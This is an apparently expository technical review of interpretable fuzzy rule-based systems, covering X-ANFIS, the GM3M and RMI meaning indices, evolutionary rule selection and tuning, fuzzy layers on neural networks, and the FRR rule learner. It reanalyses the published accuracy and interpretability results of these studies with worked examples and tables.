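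The system uses Cauchy curves, μ(x) = 1/(1 + ((x − c)/γ)²), which fall off more slowly than Gaussians. Five widths from the centre, membership is about 0.04 for a Cauchy curve and less than 0.00001 for a Gaussian. This difference can matter when the curves start narrow, as a preliminary test with 30 rules on power-plant data showed. The researchers started the curves at six widths, from 1 down to about 0.03, and measured R², the share of the variation in the output that a model explains. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The Cauchy models scored about 0.94 from every starting width. The Gaussian models did equally well from wide starts but fell to almost −4 from the two narrowest.

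Khaled and colleagues attribute the failure partly to gradients that grow very large when a Gaussian is narrow. They also note that the long tails of Cauchy curves keep rules firing, which is probably the more important reason. A value far from every narrow Gaussian activates practically no rule, so the system has almost nothing to average. However, the long tails make the model harder to interpret, because every rule fires to some degree on every input.

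The main experiment used nine regression data sets with between 308 and 35,040 examples, and every model had five rules. It compared X-ANFIS with plain ANFIS using Gaussian curves, and with a weighted-sum version that added the separation penalty to the prediction error. The researchers trained the weighted-sum version 500 times on each data set, with penalty weights from 0.01 to 10. X-ANFIS reached a mean distance D of 0.50 on all nine data sets.

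| Data set | Plain ANFIS, R² | Plain ANFIS, D | Weighted sum, R² | Weighted sum, D | X-ANFIS, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.09 to 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.75 | 0.11 to 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.15 | −0.30 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.50 | 0.86 |
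| Bike hire, daily | 0.95 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Bike hire, hourly | 0.96 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.53 | 0.04 to 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Power plant | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.44 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Superconductivity | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 to 0.52 | 0.06 to 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Steel industry energy | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.20 to 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.51 | 0.34 |

On eight of the nine data sets, X-ANFIS's R² was within 0.03 of plain ANFIS's, and on daily bike hire it was slightly higher. On the ninth, airfoil noise, R² fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the loss is probably real. If D measures readability, the study suggests that clearly separated sets usually reduce accuracy only slightly.

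The evidence is weaker than one might expect from 5,032 models, because 5,000 of them are weighted-sum runs and only 10 are X-ANFIS models. Plain ANFIS also used a different kind of curve in the main experiment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. There is no linear baseline either, so readers can't tell how many of the nine problems needed fuzzy rules.

### What a distance of 0.50 means

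The distance D was the same for the sensible fan and the cancelling one, so a high value doesn't guarantee separate sets. A value of 0.50 is also hard to reach with five sets, though the paper doesn't comment on this. Khaled and colleagues report that the centres and widths are bounded between 0 and 1. The four gaps between five centres can therefore add up to at most 1, which makes the average gap at most 0.25. The rest of the 0.50 has to come from differences in width.

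If the centres are evenly spaced, neighbouring widths must differ by √(0.50² − 0.25²) ≈ 0.43. The widths can't keep increasing by 0.43, because the fifth would be far above 1, so they have to go up and down, for example by alternating between 0.10 and 0.53. Suppose the five curves stand for "very low" to "very high", with the wide ones at "low" and "high". A value of 0.75, three-quarters of the way up the range, would be "low" to degree 0.53 but "medium" to degree only 0.14. The partition would score 0.50 and put the words in the wrong order.

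Spacing the five centres unevenly within the range doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring widths must still differ by at least 0.25 on average. The measure even allows two sets to share a centre. If both peak at 0.5 and their widths are 0.10 and 0.60, D is exactly 0.50, and a reader would have to call both "medium".

Alternatively, some centres may have ended up outside the range of the data. With equal widths, centres 0.50 apart would span a distance of 2, twice that range. A set labelled "very high" could then peak at a value no input reaches.

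The paper's ten-rule test on the power-plant data is even more puzzling. Khaled and colleagues describe the X-ANFIS curves as almost evenly spaced and report a D of about 0.50. But ten evenly spaced centres within the range are at most 0.11 apart, so the widths of neighbouring curves would have to differ by about 0.49 to give that D. If the widths were similar, D would be only about 0.11, which is what plain ANFIS scored on the same data with five rules.

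The code is public, so anyone can print the trained centres and widths and see which explanation is right. Until someone does, the score of 0.50 is weak evidence that the sets are readable. Reporting the Jaccard index or the possibility measure for the same models would help, because both depend on how much the curves overlap.

### Why the weighted sums did worse

Khaled and colleagues attribute the poor results of the weighted-sum version to the shape of the Pareto front, the set of models for which no objective can be improved without worsening another. Minimising a weighted sum can miss parts of this front. Suppose three models have prediction errors of 1, 6 and 9 and separation penalties of 9, 6 and 1. None is worse than another on both counts, so all three are on the front. But the middle model never has the lowest weighted sum, because it beats the first only if the penalty's weight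 is more than 1.67 times the error's, and the last only if it is less than 0.6 times the error's.

This limitation is real, but it can't explain the results in the table. On the power-plant data, the best weighted-sum model had an R² of 0.84 and the best-separated one had a D of 0.49, whereas X-ANFIS had 0.92 and 0.50. If the individual pairs of sets are also close to the target, X-ANFIS has both a lower error and a lower penalty than any of the 500 weighted-sum models, so its weighted sum is lower whatever the weights. The weighted-sum runs therefore missed a good minimum of their own objective, perhaps because of the step size or the scaling of the penalty.

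The same pattern holds on most of the other data sets, and X-ANFIS matched or exceeded the highest R² from the weighted-sum runs on all nine. Taking the two steps in turn may well make such a system easier to train. But a better-tuned weighted sum might have done much better than these runs, and the study doesn't show how well Valente de Oliveira's penalties would work with modern training methods.

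### Fifty rules and eighty-one inputs

When the researchers increased X-ANFIS to 50 rules, they had to either violate coverage or sacrifice the meaning of the sets. They conclude that the difficulty grows with the number of rules, not the number of inputs.

The design is partly the reason. Every rule in X-ANFIS has its own fuzzy set for each input, so 50 rules mean 50 curves along the same range, on average no more than about 0.02 apart. That is too many to give each a distinct name for an input such as temperature. A grid with three shared terms on each of four inputs has 81 rules, which is still a lot to read, but it has only three curves per input, so the terms can stay far apart. Adding rules therefore makes the terms harder to tell apart only when each new rule has its own sets.

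Khaled and colleagues also say that the 81 inputs of the superconductivity data posed no interpretability challenge, but this is true only of the separation score, which is computed one input at a time. A model with five rules and 81 inputs has 405 curves, and each rule has 81 conditions joined by AND. They deliberately leave rule length and the number of inputs to other methods, but anyone reading the model still has to deal with both.

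### Keeping the words fixed

The same researchers had already taken a simpler approach to a water-treatment problem. In *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2025) chose the fuzzy sets in advance and did not let the algorithm adjust them. Forward osmosis draws water through a membrane towards a more concentrated "draw solution". The task was to predict the flow through the membrane from 709 laboratory measurements. This problem does seem to need a nonlinear model. In earlier work by others, linear regression accounted for 51.6% of the variation and a neural network for 94.5%.

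The researchers first used chemistry to reduce the number of inputs. They replaced concentrations and temperatures with the resulting difference in osmotic pressure, and averaged two flow velocities. They also built a separate model for each combination of membrane type and orientation, which don't change within a plant. That left three inputs: the molecular weight of the draw solution, the pressure difference and the mean velocity. Each input had three evenly spaced sets called low, medium and high, which makes 27 rules. The program then removed every rule that contributed less than 1% of the total firing strength on the training data, leaving 15.

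The algorithm had only to fit the conclusions, which were linear equations. Without a penalty on their size, the coefficients became extremely large. Even the first version with ridge regression contained a rule like those of the cancelling fan. The rule for three medium inputs had a constant of −14.88, although the normalised output had a range of only about 6.2. The neighbouring rules had to offset it. The researchers then tried 100 penalty strengths and kept the one with the lowest error. The constant changed to −0.48, and the average percentage error fell from 32% to 7%.

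Here the more sensible rules were also more accurate. The penalty restricted the choice of models, which helped prevent overfitting with so few data, consistent with Dziugaite and colleagues' argument. The 7% is probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers appear to have used the test data to choose the penalty.

They compared this model with a TSK system built from clusters and simplified after training by a method derived from that of Setnes and colleagues. The program merged sets when their Jaccard index passed a threshold. Changing the threshold hardly affected accuracy but greatly changed the number of merged sets. At the chosen threshold of 0.65, the program removed about 30 sets on average. The best of 100 runs produced a model with 18 rules and an average error of about 8.2%.

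Khaled and colleagues consider the grid model easier to read in both structure and meaning, but their printout suggests that the clustered model has the simpler structure. To the one decimal place shown, its 18 rules include only four distinct ones, which appear eight, six, three and one times. Because the system averages its rules, eight copies of a rule act as one rule with eight times the weight. A reader could therefore study four weighted rules, compared with 15 rules in the grid model. The merging had simplified the clustered model far more than its rule count indicates, but nobody had removed the duplicates.

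The argument for the grid model is that its fuzzy sets are more meaningful, and the plotted curves are more helpful than the scores for judging this. The plots show three distinct sets for pressure in the grid model and heavily overlapping ones in the clustered model. The published scores are 0.115 for the grid model and 2.610 for the clustered model, where lower is better. But the stated formula, 1/(1 + S), where S is the distance called D in the later study, can't exceed 1. The later study also counts high values of D as good, so the two studies' scores can't be compared.

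Fixing the sets guarantees that training won't change what "high pressure" means, but the expert may still have placed them badly. Evenly spaced sets don't suit these data well, because the values of several inputs bunch towards the low end. Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that moving the curves might reduce the error further, at the risk that the curves would no longer match their words. A compromise is to let the curves move while tracking how far they depart from the originals, and researchers have mostly done this with evolutionary algorithms.

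## Evolutionary tuning with a score for preserved meaning

Evolutionary algorithms can adjust a system's curves while tracking how far each one has moved, because they work with almost any score that a program can calculate. Gradient descent relies on small changes, so it is poorly suited to deleting a rule. An evolutionary algorithm can handle such a change because it only has to compare complete models and keep the better ones. Gacto Colorado (2010), in *Optimización Evolutiva Multi-Objetivo de Medidas de Complejidad e Interpretabilidad Semántica*, calls a fuzzy system improved by such an algorithm a genetic fuzzy system. The algorithm may revise the rules, the curves or even the definition of AND, as long as the choice can be written as a string of numbers.

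### How the algorithm edits a fuzzy system

This line of work began with choosing rules. In 1995 Ishibuchi, Nozaki and colleagues, who had published the rice model with 243 constants a year earlier, used a genetic algorithm to pick classification rules from a larger collection. According to *A Review on the Interpretability-Accuracy Trade-Off in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Fuzzy Systems (EMOFS)*, they wanted to classify as many examples correctly as possible with as few rules as possible. Even 65 candidate rules have about 37 billion billion subsets, too many for a program to try them all.

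Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability*, combined rule selection with tuning, which means adjusting the curves after the rules exist. They start from rules found by the Wang–Mendel method and from evenly spaced triangles. Each candidate model is a string with one part for the rules and one for the curves. For the two-rule fan, it would be

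1 1 | 15 25 35 | 25 35 45.

The 1s mean that the model keeps both rules. The other numbers are the left foot, peak and right foot of "warm", followed by those of "hot".

The algorithm makes new candidates by mixing pairs of existing ones. For each curve number, it draws a random value from the range between the two parents' values, extended at each end by half the range's width. If "warm" peaks at 24 °C in one parent and 26 °C in the other, the child's peak falls somewhere between 23 and 27 °C. For each rule, the child copies the one or zero from the parent whose curves in that rule are more similar to its own, because a rule may work well with one set of curves and badly with another. A random mutation then sometimes changes one curve number and deletes one rule. Mutation never restores a rule, which pushes the search towards small rule bases.

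Fixed limits prevent the worst distortions. A foot or a peak can move at most half the distance between them, so the peak of "warm" must stay between 20 and 30 °C and the peak of "hot" between 30 and 40 °C. The two peaks can meet at 30 °C but can't swap places.

### Why the search returns many models

If error were the only objective, the algorithm could rank all candidates from best to worst. When it also has to keep the number of rules low, a larger model may be more accurate and a smaller one easier to read, so the search returns a Pareto front instead of one best model.

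Gacto and her co-authors used three objectives: low error, few rules and a high score for preserved meaning. Their algorithm is a modified version of SPEA2, a standard method for this kind of search. It favours candidates that few others beat on every objective. It also favours candidates that differ from the rest, so that the final collection covers the whole front. The user then chooses a model from the front and can compare the options before deciding how much accuracy to give up for fewer rules or better-preserved meaning, whereas with a weighted sum someone has to fix the weights before the search starts.

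Adding objectives makes the search less effective, as the 2012 review also notes. For this reason, Gacto and colleagues did not include the number of input variables as an objective. They also favoured accuracy, which they considered the hardest objective, by gradually restricting the choice of parents to the more accurate half of the front.

### Three ways a triangle can change

The score for preserved meaning is called GM3M, because it is the geometric mean of three metrics. Each metric compares a tuned triangle with the original. If the original has its feet at a and c and its peak at b, and a′, b′ and c′ are the tuned values, the metrics are:

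- Displacement of the peak: δ = 1 − |b′ − b| / I, where I is the furthest the peak may move.
- Balance of the two sides: γ = min(r, r′) / max(r, r′), where r = (b − a)/(c − b) is the width of the left side divided by the width of the right side, and r′ is the same ratio after tuning.
- Area: ρ = min(A, A′) / max(A, A′), where A = (c − a)/2 and A′ is the area after tuning.

For a whole model, the program takes the lowest δ, the lowest γ and the lowest ρ found among all the curves, and combines them:

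GM3M = ∛(δγρ).

The result runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that no curve has changed.

Suppose tuning moves "warm" from (15, 25, 35) to (17, 27, 33). The peak has moved 2 degrees out of a possible 5, so δ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The two sides were equally wide, but the left is now 10 degrees wide and the right 6, so γ = 6/10 = 0.6. The area has fallen from 10 to 8, so ρ = 0.8. The index is ∛(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.66. After tuning, 25 °C is warm to degree 0.8 instead of completely warm, and 33 °C, which was slightly warm, is no longer warm at all.

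Because the index multiplies the metrics, one low value lowers it even when the other two are high. If the triangle shifts 4.5 degrees without changing shape, γ and ρ stay at 1 but the index falls to 0.46. At 5 degrees the index is 0, because "warm" now peaks halfway between the old "warm" and the old "hot".

Taking the lowest values makes the index harder to interpret. A model with three terms on each of 16 variables has 48 curves, and distorting just one can lower the model's score to 0.5. The lowest δ, γ and ρ may also come from three different curves. The index therefore limits the distortion of any word, but it doesn't show which words changed or how many.

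### Tuning for accuracy alone

Gacto and colleagues tested the method on nine real regression problems. They compared tuning alone, rule selection alone and both together, each with and without the readability objectives. Each search could evaluate up to 100,000 candidates, and they averaged the results of 30 runs on each problem.

Preserving meaning did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. The full method, with all three objectives, had the lowest test error of all versions on all nine problems, including those optimized only for accuracy. Even the most accurate model on its front had fewer rules and a higher GM3M than the model found by tuning and selecting for accuracy alone.

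That can't be true of the models themselves. Both searches could choose from the same curves and rules, so a perfect search for low training error would do at least as well without the extra objectives. The accuracy-only search must have missed good models or fitted the training data too closely. Gacto and colleagues think the extra objectives helped the search by keeping the candidates more varied. This is plausible, but they attribute part of the improvement to their modified algorithm, which also worked with 200 candidates at a time instead of 61. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

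The other results are easier to interpret. When the algorithm could only tune, the most interpretable models had a GM3M near 1 and still reduced the test error of the starting rules by about 37%. When it could also delete rules, the models in the middle of the front had a higher GM3M with about the same error, and the most interpretable ones had a lower error with about the same GM3M. This is likely because an algorithm that can't remove a bad rule has to bend the curves to compensate for it.

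### Models without shared words

GM3M originally applied only to named triangular fuzzy sets. In 2014, *Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs*, by Galende, Gacto and colleagues, extended it to other shapes and to approximate systems, whose sets have no names. The program matches each unnamed set to the nearest word in a reference partition by comparing the midpoints of the intervals where membership is at least 0.5. It then calculates GM3M for the pair and prints the word with its score.

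With the fan's "warm" as the reference, an unnamed triangle of the same width would appear in the rule as "warm, 0.93" whether it peaked at 24 °C or 26 °C, because the index ignores the direction of the shift. The label gives a reader a rough idea of the condition, but not whether it is a cooler or hotter version of "warm".

Galende and colleagues also introduced the Rule Meaning Index (RMI) to detect a problem that GM3M can't. To score a rule, the program enters values that fully satisfy all the rule's conditions, runs the whole system, and finds the degree to which the output belongs to the rule's conclusion. The model's score is the lowest score among its rules.

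In the dyeing model, for example, rule 6 concludes a medium yield, but averaging with rule 2 brings the output to 60. If "medium" peaks at 50 and reaches zero at 70, then 60 belongs to it only to degree 0.5, and rule 6 scores 0.5. GM3M would still be 1, because the fuzzy sets for the expert's words haven't changed. A fan rule that concludes −500 where the fan runs at 40 would score 0 with any sensible curve around −500.

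This can happen even with untuned words. On two of the nine data sets in the 2014 study, one of the starting methods produced rule bases with a GM3M of 1.00 and an RMI of 0.00. The words were evenly spaced and unchanged, but the system completely contradicted the conclusion of at least one rule. RMI is probably the more useful index for someone who wants to trust individual rules, although it tests each rule only where its conditions hold best.

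### What the preserved meaning cost

The 2014 experiment had four objectives: error, number of rules, GM3M and RMI. The table shows the results for linguistic models whose starting rules came from a method that learns one rule at a time. The starting words were evenly spaced, so their GM3M was 1. "Middle" is the median model on the trade-off front between error and GM3M. The errors are mean squared errors on test data.

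| Data set | Start: error | Start: rules | Most accurate: error | Most accurate: rules | Most accurate: GM3M | Middle: error | Middle: GM3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic strength | 5.26 | 75.4 | 2.38 | 32.0 | 0.71 | 2.39 | 0.75 |
| Earthquakes | 0.06 | 227.6 | 0.04 | 96.5 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Electrical maintenance | 133,565 | 88.8 | 37,644 | 32.5 | 0.54 | 38,261 | 0.61 |
| Abalone | 24.72 | 50.2 | 5.56 | 13.0 | 0.47 | 5.71 | 0.57 |
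| Stock prices | 16.91 | 45.6 | 3.28 | 14.1 | 0.47 | 3.65 | 0.57 |
| Weather, Izmir | 39.48 | 52.4 | 3.05 | 13.0 | 0.61 | 3.24 | 0.68 |
| Weather, Ankara | 53.53 | 45.6 | 5.65 | 9.5 | 0.57 | 5.86 | 0.65 |
| Mortgage rates | 2.00 | 31.4 | 0.09 | 9.0 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Treasury rates | 2.68 | 33.0 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Moving from the most accurate model to the middle one raises GM3M from 0.56 to 0.64 on average. Based on these rounded figures, error increases most for stock prices, by 11%, and hardly at all for several other data sets. The number of rules barely changes.

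Preserving slightly more meaning therefore added little error, but the gain was small. A score of 0.64 is slightly worse than the 0.66 of the tuned "warm", which no longer covered 33 °C. Using fewer rules increased the error much more. On the electrical data, going from 32.5 rules to 24.5 raised the error by 65%, and on the mortgage data, going from 9.0 to 6.4 raised it from 0.09 to 0.24.

Giving up shared words altogether had a larger effect on accuracy. The best approximate models, which came from a neuro-fuzzy method called FasArt, had lower errors on six of the nine data sets than the linguistic models that started from NEFPROX. On stock prices and the Ankara weather, the linguistic models' errors were more than twice as large. The linguistic models were slightly better on the mortgage and treasury data, and they needed 22 rules on average, compared with 39 for the approximate models.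 Galende and colleagues treat the two sets of models as equivalent in accuracy because a statistical test found no significant difference, but the p-value was 0.100, right at the threshold of 0.10.

It would be fairer to say that shared words reduce accuracy considerably on some problems but not at all on others. The comparison also lacks a linear baseline.

### Deleting rules without touching the words

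Rey, Galende and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-objective based FRBSs for trade-off improvement in Accuracy and Interpretability*, used the same nine data sets but did not move any of the curves. Their algorithm only decides which rules to keep. They add relevance, a measure of how much each rule contributes to the output, to the usual objectives of accuracy and interpretability.

The relevance calculation treats the output as a weighted sum of the rules' conclusions, as ANFIS does, which turns the rule base into a linear regression. One version, orthogonal least squares, scores each rule by the share of the variation in the recorded outputs that it explains beyond the rules already counted. A rule that fires often but duplicates one already counted therefore gets a low score.

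The table shows the average changes from the starting rule bases when the number of rules served as the measure of interpretability.

| Starting method | Model on the front | Reduction in rules | Reduction in test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEFPROX | Fewest rules | 86.8% | 30.9% |
| NEFPROX | Middle | 77.4% | 53.5% |
| NEFPROX | Most accurate | 63.2% | 60.4% |
| One rule at a time | Fewest rules | 83.2% | 40.1% |
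| One rule at a time | Middle | 75.8% | 63.2% |
| One rule at a time | Most accurate | 54.1% | 71.0% |

The models were clearly more accurate than the originals even with more than four-fifths of the rules deleted. The gains were this large partly because the starting rule bases were poor, since a method that learns one rule at a time can easily produce rules that interfere with each other.

These figures also help to show how much of the improvement in the 2014 results required moving the curves. In the 2014 table, the most accurate models reduce the test error by about 77% on average. Rey and colleagues reached 71% from the same kind of starting rules without moving any curves. The comparison is rough because the starting rule bases may not have been identical, but it suggests that most of the gain came from removing bad rules, which left the meaning of the words unchanged. Tuning the curves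 then removed perhaps a fifth of the remaining error. That is worth having for some purposes, but for others a reader might sensibly prefer the original curves.

Relevance alone was a poor guide to which rules to keep. Earlier methods ranked the rules by relevance and discarded those at the bottom. Rey and colleagues found that some rules with low relevance were important for a good balance, while some with high relevance had to be removed. This is probably because the ranking measures each rule's contribution to the full rule base, and that contribution changes when other rules are removed.

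### Close to what?

The main objection to GM3M is that it measures closeness to the starting partition, which may not have been meaningful. Gacto and colleagues acknowledge that the index is relative. They recommend that an expert supply the initial curves, because meanings depend on the problem and the person, but their own experiments used evenly spaced triangles.

Evenly spaced labels can fit ordinary usage badly. Suppose incomes in a data set run from 0 to $1 million, and the program places "low" at 0, "medium" at $500,000 and "high" at $1 million. Few people would call half a million dollars a medium income. Moving the peak of "medium" towards $60,000 would fit ordinary usage better, but GM3M would fall. The limits on movement would also stop the peak at $250,000, where the index reaches 0. A high score here would only show that tuning had kept the labels close to their poor starting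 positions.

Scoring a model against its original curves can reasonably be defended. Gacto Colorado points out that absolute measures, such as those for coverage and distinguishability, aren't fully accepted either, because interpretability depends so much on the context and the user. Three well-separated curves can still be in the wrong places for their words. If a dyer has drawn the curve for "long time" herself, she needs a score that penalises any departure from it. GM3M works well for measuring how far a model has drifted from an agreed vocabulary, but someone has to agree on the vocabulary first. None of these experiments involved readers, so they don't show how much drift a person would notice or mind.

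### What researchers use now

Researchers still use genetic algorithms to build fuzzy models, for instance to forecast the output of solar panels, but GM3M doesn't seem to have become a standard measure. Even Rey and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2014 study, didn't use it two years later. They measured the numbers of rules and fuzzy sets, the similarity of the sets, and contradictions between rules. They also say that evolutionary searches do less well with measures of meaning than with measures of size, which may help explain why counting rules has remained popular.

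Recent work has tended to avoid the question of drift or to measure something else. In their 2025 desalination study, Khaled and colleagues kept the curves fixed, so GM3M would always have been 1. In X-ANFIS in 2026, they let the curves move and scored the distance D between neighbouring curves, which requires no starting partition. This avoids the objection that the starting partition may be bad, but it also loses the protection that a good one offers. D did not distinguish the fan with cancelling rules from the sensible fan. With the sensible fan as the reference, the fan with cancelling rules scores only 0.44 on the extended version of GM3M, mainly because its curves are so much wider.

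## Large data sets: deep fuzzy systems and compact rule learners

A rule with a hundred conditions is hard to read even if each word in it stays close to its original meaning. Most of the fuzzy models described so far had fewer than 20 inputs, whereas a medical database can have hundreds of columns and even a tiny photograph has hundreds of pixels. To handle more inputs, some researchers use a large neural network to condense them into a smaller set of features for the fuzzy system. Others decide in advance how many rules and conditions a reader can handle, and look for the most accurate model within those limits.

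### Why one rule takes over

Long rules cause trouble in the calculation as well as for the reader. Take two rules with one condition per input, in a system that multiplies memberships to get firing strengths. Suppose an example belongs to all of the first rule's sets to degree 0.9 and to all of the second rule's sets to degree 0.8. The ratio of the two firing strengths is (0.9/0.8)ⁿ for n inputs, and the averaging formula turns it into these shares:

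| Inputs | First rule's strength divided by second's | First rule's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.125 | 53% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 100 | about 130,000 | 99.999% |

With 100 inputs, the example still fits both rules almost equally well, but the second has practically no effect on the output. The system therefore no longer blends its rules, although blending was the main reason for making them fuzzy. The second rule is also hard to train, because changing it barely changes the error.

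In 2021, Cui, Wu and Xu proposed widening the sets as one remedy. Making a Gaussian curve k times as wide raises every membership to the power 1/k². With 100 inputs and curves ten times as wide, the ratio falls from 130,000 back to 1.125.

This makes the words less meaningful, as in the fan example with cancelling rules. Suppose "warm" is a Gaussian curve centred on 25 °C with a width of 5 degrees. If the curve becomes ten times as wide, a room at 0 °C is warm to degree 0.88.

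A designer can get the same numbers without changing the curves by taking the hundredth root of each product. The words then keep their meaning, but AND no longer has its usual one. If an example fully satisfies 99 conditions and the last only to degree 0.01, the rule now fires to degree 0.95 instead of 0.01, so a reader can no longer assume that every condition has to hold.

Short rules avoid the problem. With three conditions, memberships of 0.9 and 0.8 give a ratio of only 1.4.

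### Fuzzy rules on top of a neural network

A convolutional neural network turns the pixels of an image into features step by step, and its last layers use those features to pick a class. In *DCNFIS*, Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues (2023) replaced the last layers of three existing designs with a modified ANFIS, then trained each network as a whole. The fuzzy part has one rule per class, so a network that recognises ten kinds of clothing has ten rules.

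The program adds the logarithms of the memberships instead of multiplying the memberships. This keeps very small products from being rounded to zero, but it doesn't stop one rule from dominating. In the example above, the two sums differ by 11.8, and the last step of the network turns that difference back into a factor of 130,000. Dominance matters less here, though, because each class has only one rule, so a dominant rule only means a confident prediction.

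Replacing the last layers hardly changed the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best fuzzy version scored 96.68% and the same network without fuzzy rules scored 96.62%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 77.53% and 78.50%. The fuzzy version was more accurate in five of ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. Yeganejou and colleagues report two statistically significant differences, but their averages and standard deviations suggest four. In all four, the ordinary network was more accurate, by at most one percentage point.

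The accuracy figures don't show how hard the rules are to read. A rule's conclusion might be "ankle boot", but its IF part is a long list of curves, one for every feature the network extracts, and these features have no names. The researchers acknowledge that the translation into fuzzy rules applies only to the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer.

The curves also say less about the features than they appear to. For a single feature x, going by the paper's gradient formulas, a class's score is

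−½β(x − μ)² + Wx + b,

where μ is the centre of the fuzzy set, β sets its width, and W and b belong to the conclusion. With β = 1, a set centred on 2 with W = 0 and b = 0 gives exactly the same score for every x as a set centred on 0 with W = 2 and b = −2. Prediction error can't tell these two versions apart, so nothing in the data settles where the set should be. The fan with cancelling rules had a similar fault.

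To explain a rule, the researchers treat the examples within its fuzzy region as a cluster and find the medoid, the member closest on average to the others. They then compute a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the network's decision for that image. They compare the maps for a typical dress and a typical T-shirt and conclude that the network relies on a long vertical edge from the armpit to the hip in a dress, whereas in a T-shirt the edge fades around the middle of the torso.

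The researchers had followed the common practice of subtracting the data set's average image from every image. Their maps for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots then showed the faint outline of a top, because the data set contains so many tops that its average image looks like one. After seeing this, they stopped subtracting the average, and test accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

But anyone can compute saliency maps for an ordinary convolutional network. The fuzzy rules contributed only the choice of typical images, and a typical image may not represent its whole class. The class "T-shirt/top" includes sleeveless tops that look little like its medoid, yet the network correctly classified 31 of the 32 that the researchers picked out. The system isn't transparent in the sense used here, because readers need a second method to explain it.

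In *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules*, Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez (2026) used the unnamed features to define what the rules predict. They converted texts into lists of 512 numbers with CLIP, a model that represents both texts and images this way, and sorted the lists into three or four clusters. A genetic algorithm then searched for fuzzy rules that predict a text's cluster from measures of its sentiment, such as how positive or subjective it is. Each measure has three terms (low, medium and high), and the researchers allowed at most 15 rules with three conditions each.

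The IF parts of these rules are easy to follow. A rule might begin "IF positivity is high AND subjectivity is low", but its conclusion is "cluster 2", which has no meaning until someone reads the texts in that cluster. The rules are also a second model, which is meant to describe the result of CLIP's calculations but doesn't perform them.

On 51 comments by stroke patients about their exercises, four to six rules of about 2.4 conditions each reached an average accuracy of between 64% and 70%. On film reviews, the rules' accuracy was 36%, little better than chance. Gradient boosting, an opaque method that combines many small decision trees, reached only 40%. The main obstacle was therefore the weak link between sentiment and how CLIP arranges film reviews, rather than the shortness of the rules.

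### A fixed limit on rules and conditions

The alternative is to fix a readable form before training. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) introduced the Fuzzy Rule-based Reasoner (FRR) in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*. The user sets the maximum number of rules and of conditions per rule. Every numerical input has the same three terms (low, medium and high), and training does not change their membership functions.

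Each rule has a fixed number of slots for conditions, and the program fills them in steps:

1. For every input, the rule picks the term with the largest weight, for instance "high" for glucose.
2. Each slot picks the input with the largest weight.
3. A switch decides whether to use the slot or leave it empty, so rules can be shorter than the maximum.
4. The program multiplies the memberships of the remaining conditions.
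5. The rule with the highest resulting score decides the class.

Gradient descent can't handle such choices directly. A small change to the weight of an unchosen option doesn't change the choice, so the slope is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. FRR therefore uses the discrete choices to make predictions but substitutes an approximate slope when it updates the weights. It can also let the unchosen options contribute during training. With three terms and a parameter β set to 0.5, the chosen term counts for 0.5 and each of the others for 0.25. Once β falls to zero, only the chosen term counts.

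Multiplying the conditions also shrinks the slopes used in training. The slope for one condition is multiplied by the memberships of all the others, so if two others hold only to degree 0.1, it shrinks to a hundredth. To counter this, the researchers add a small multiple of the sum of the conditions to the product and gradually remove it during training. This raised the average accuracy from 73.5% to 76.9%. With this term in place, letting the losing options contribute made little difference.

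One printed rule base for predicting diabetes has six rules. The only rule for diabetic patients is "IF glucose level is high". The other five describe people without diabetes, for example those with a low body mass index. A single rule decides each case, as in Assilian's steam-engine controller, so the program can give that rule as the explanation without describing any averaging.

However, the printout omits the weights that also contribute to each rule's strength. These weights reflect how decisively training settled on the rule's inputs and terms. If a patient has high glucose and a low body mass index, both rules hold completely, and a reader can't tell from the sentences which rule is stronger.

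The meaning of the words also depends on the data. A value is fully "high" from the 60th percentile upwards, which may not match what a doctor would call high glucose. As published, the formula ends the set at the 80th percentile, which would leave the highest fifth of values in no set. The 80th is probably a slip for the 100th, but the formula matters to anyone checking a rule.

The experiments with FRR covered 40 data sets with 80 to 19,020 examples and 2 to 85 inputs. They also included a version of FRR that adds up the rules instead of choosing one, and a comparison with RRL, another rule learner trained by gradient descent.

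| Method | Average accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRR, one rule decides | 76.90% | 13.77 | 1.94 |
| FRR, rules added up | 78.00% | 32.32 | 1.32 |
| Genetic fuzzy classifier | 70.46% | 7.12 | 2.23 |
| RRL | 82.33% | 99.85 | 8.43 |
| CART | 80.67% | 39.75 | 5.75 |
| Linear model | 82.22% | – | – |
| Random forest | 85.87% | – | – |

FRR clearly beats the genetic algorithm, although it uses about twice as many rules. It trails the random forest, the strongest opaque method, by nine percentage points. RRL, CART and the linear model, which the paper counts as interpretable, are also more accurate than FRR, even though the abstract says FRR performs better than other explainable classifiers. The linear model leads FRR by more than five points, and on the rice data, too, one equation did better than most of the fuzzy models.

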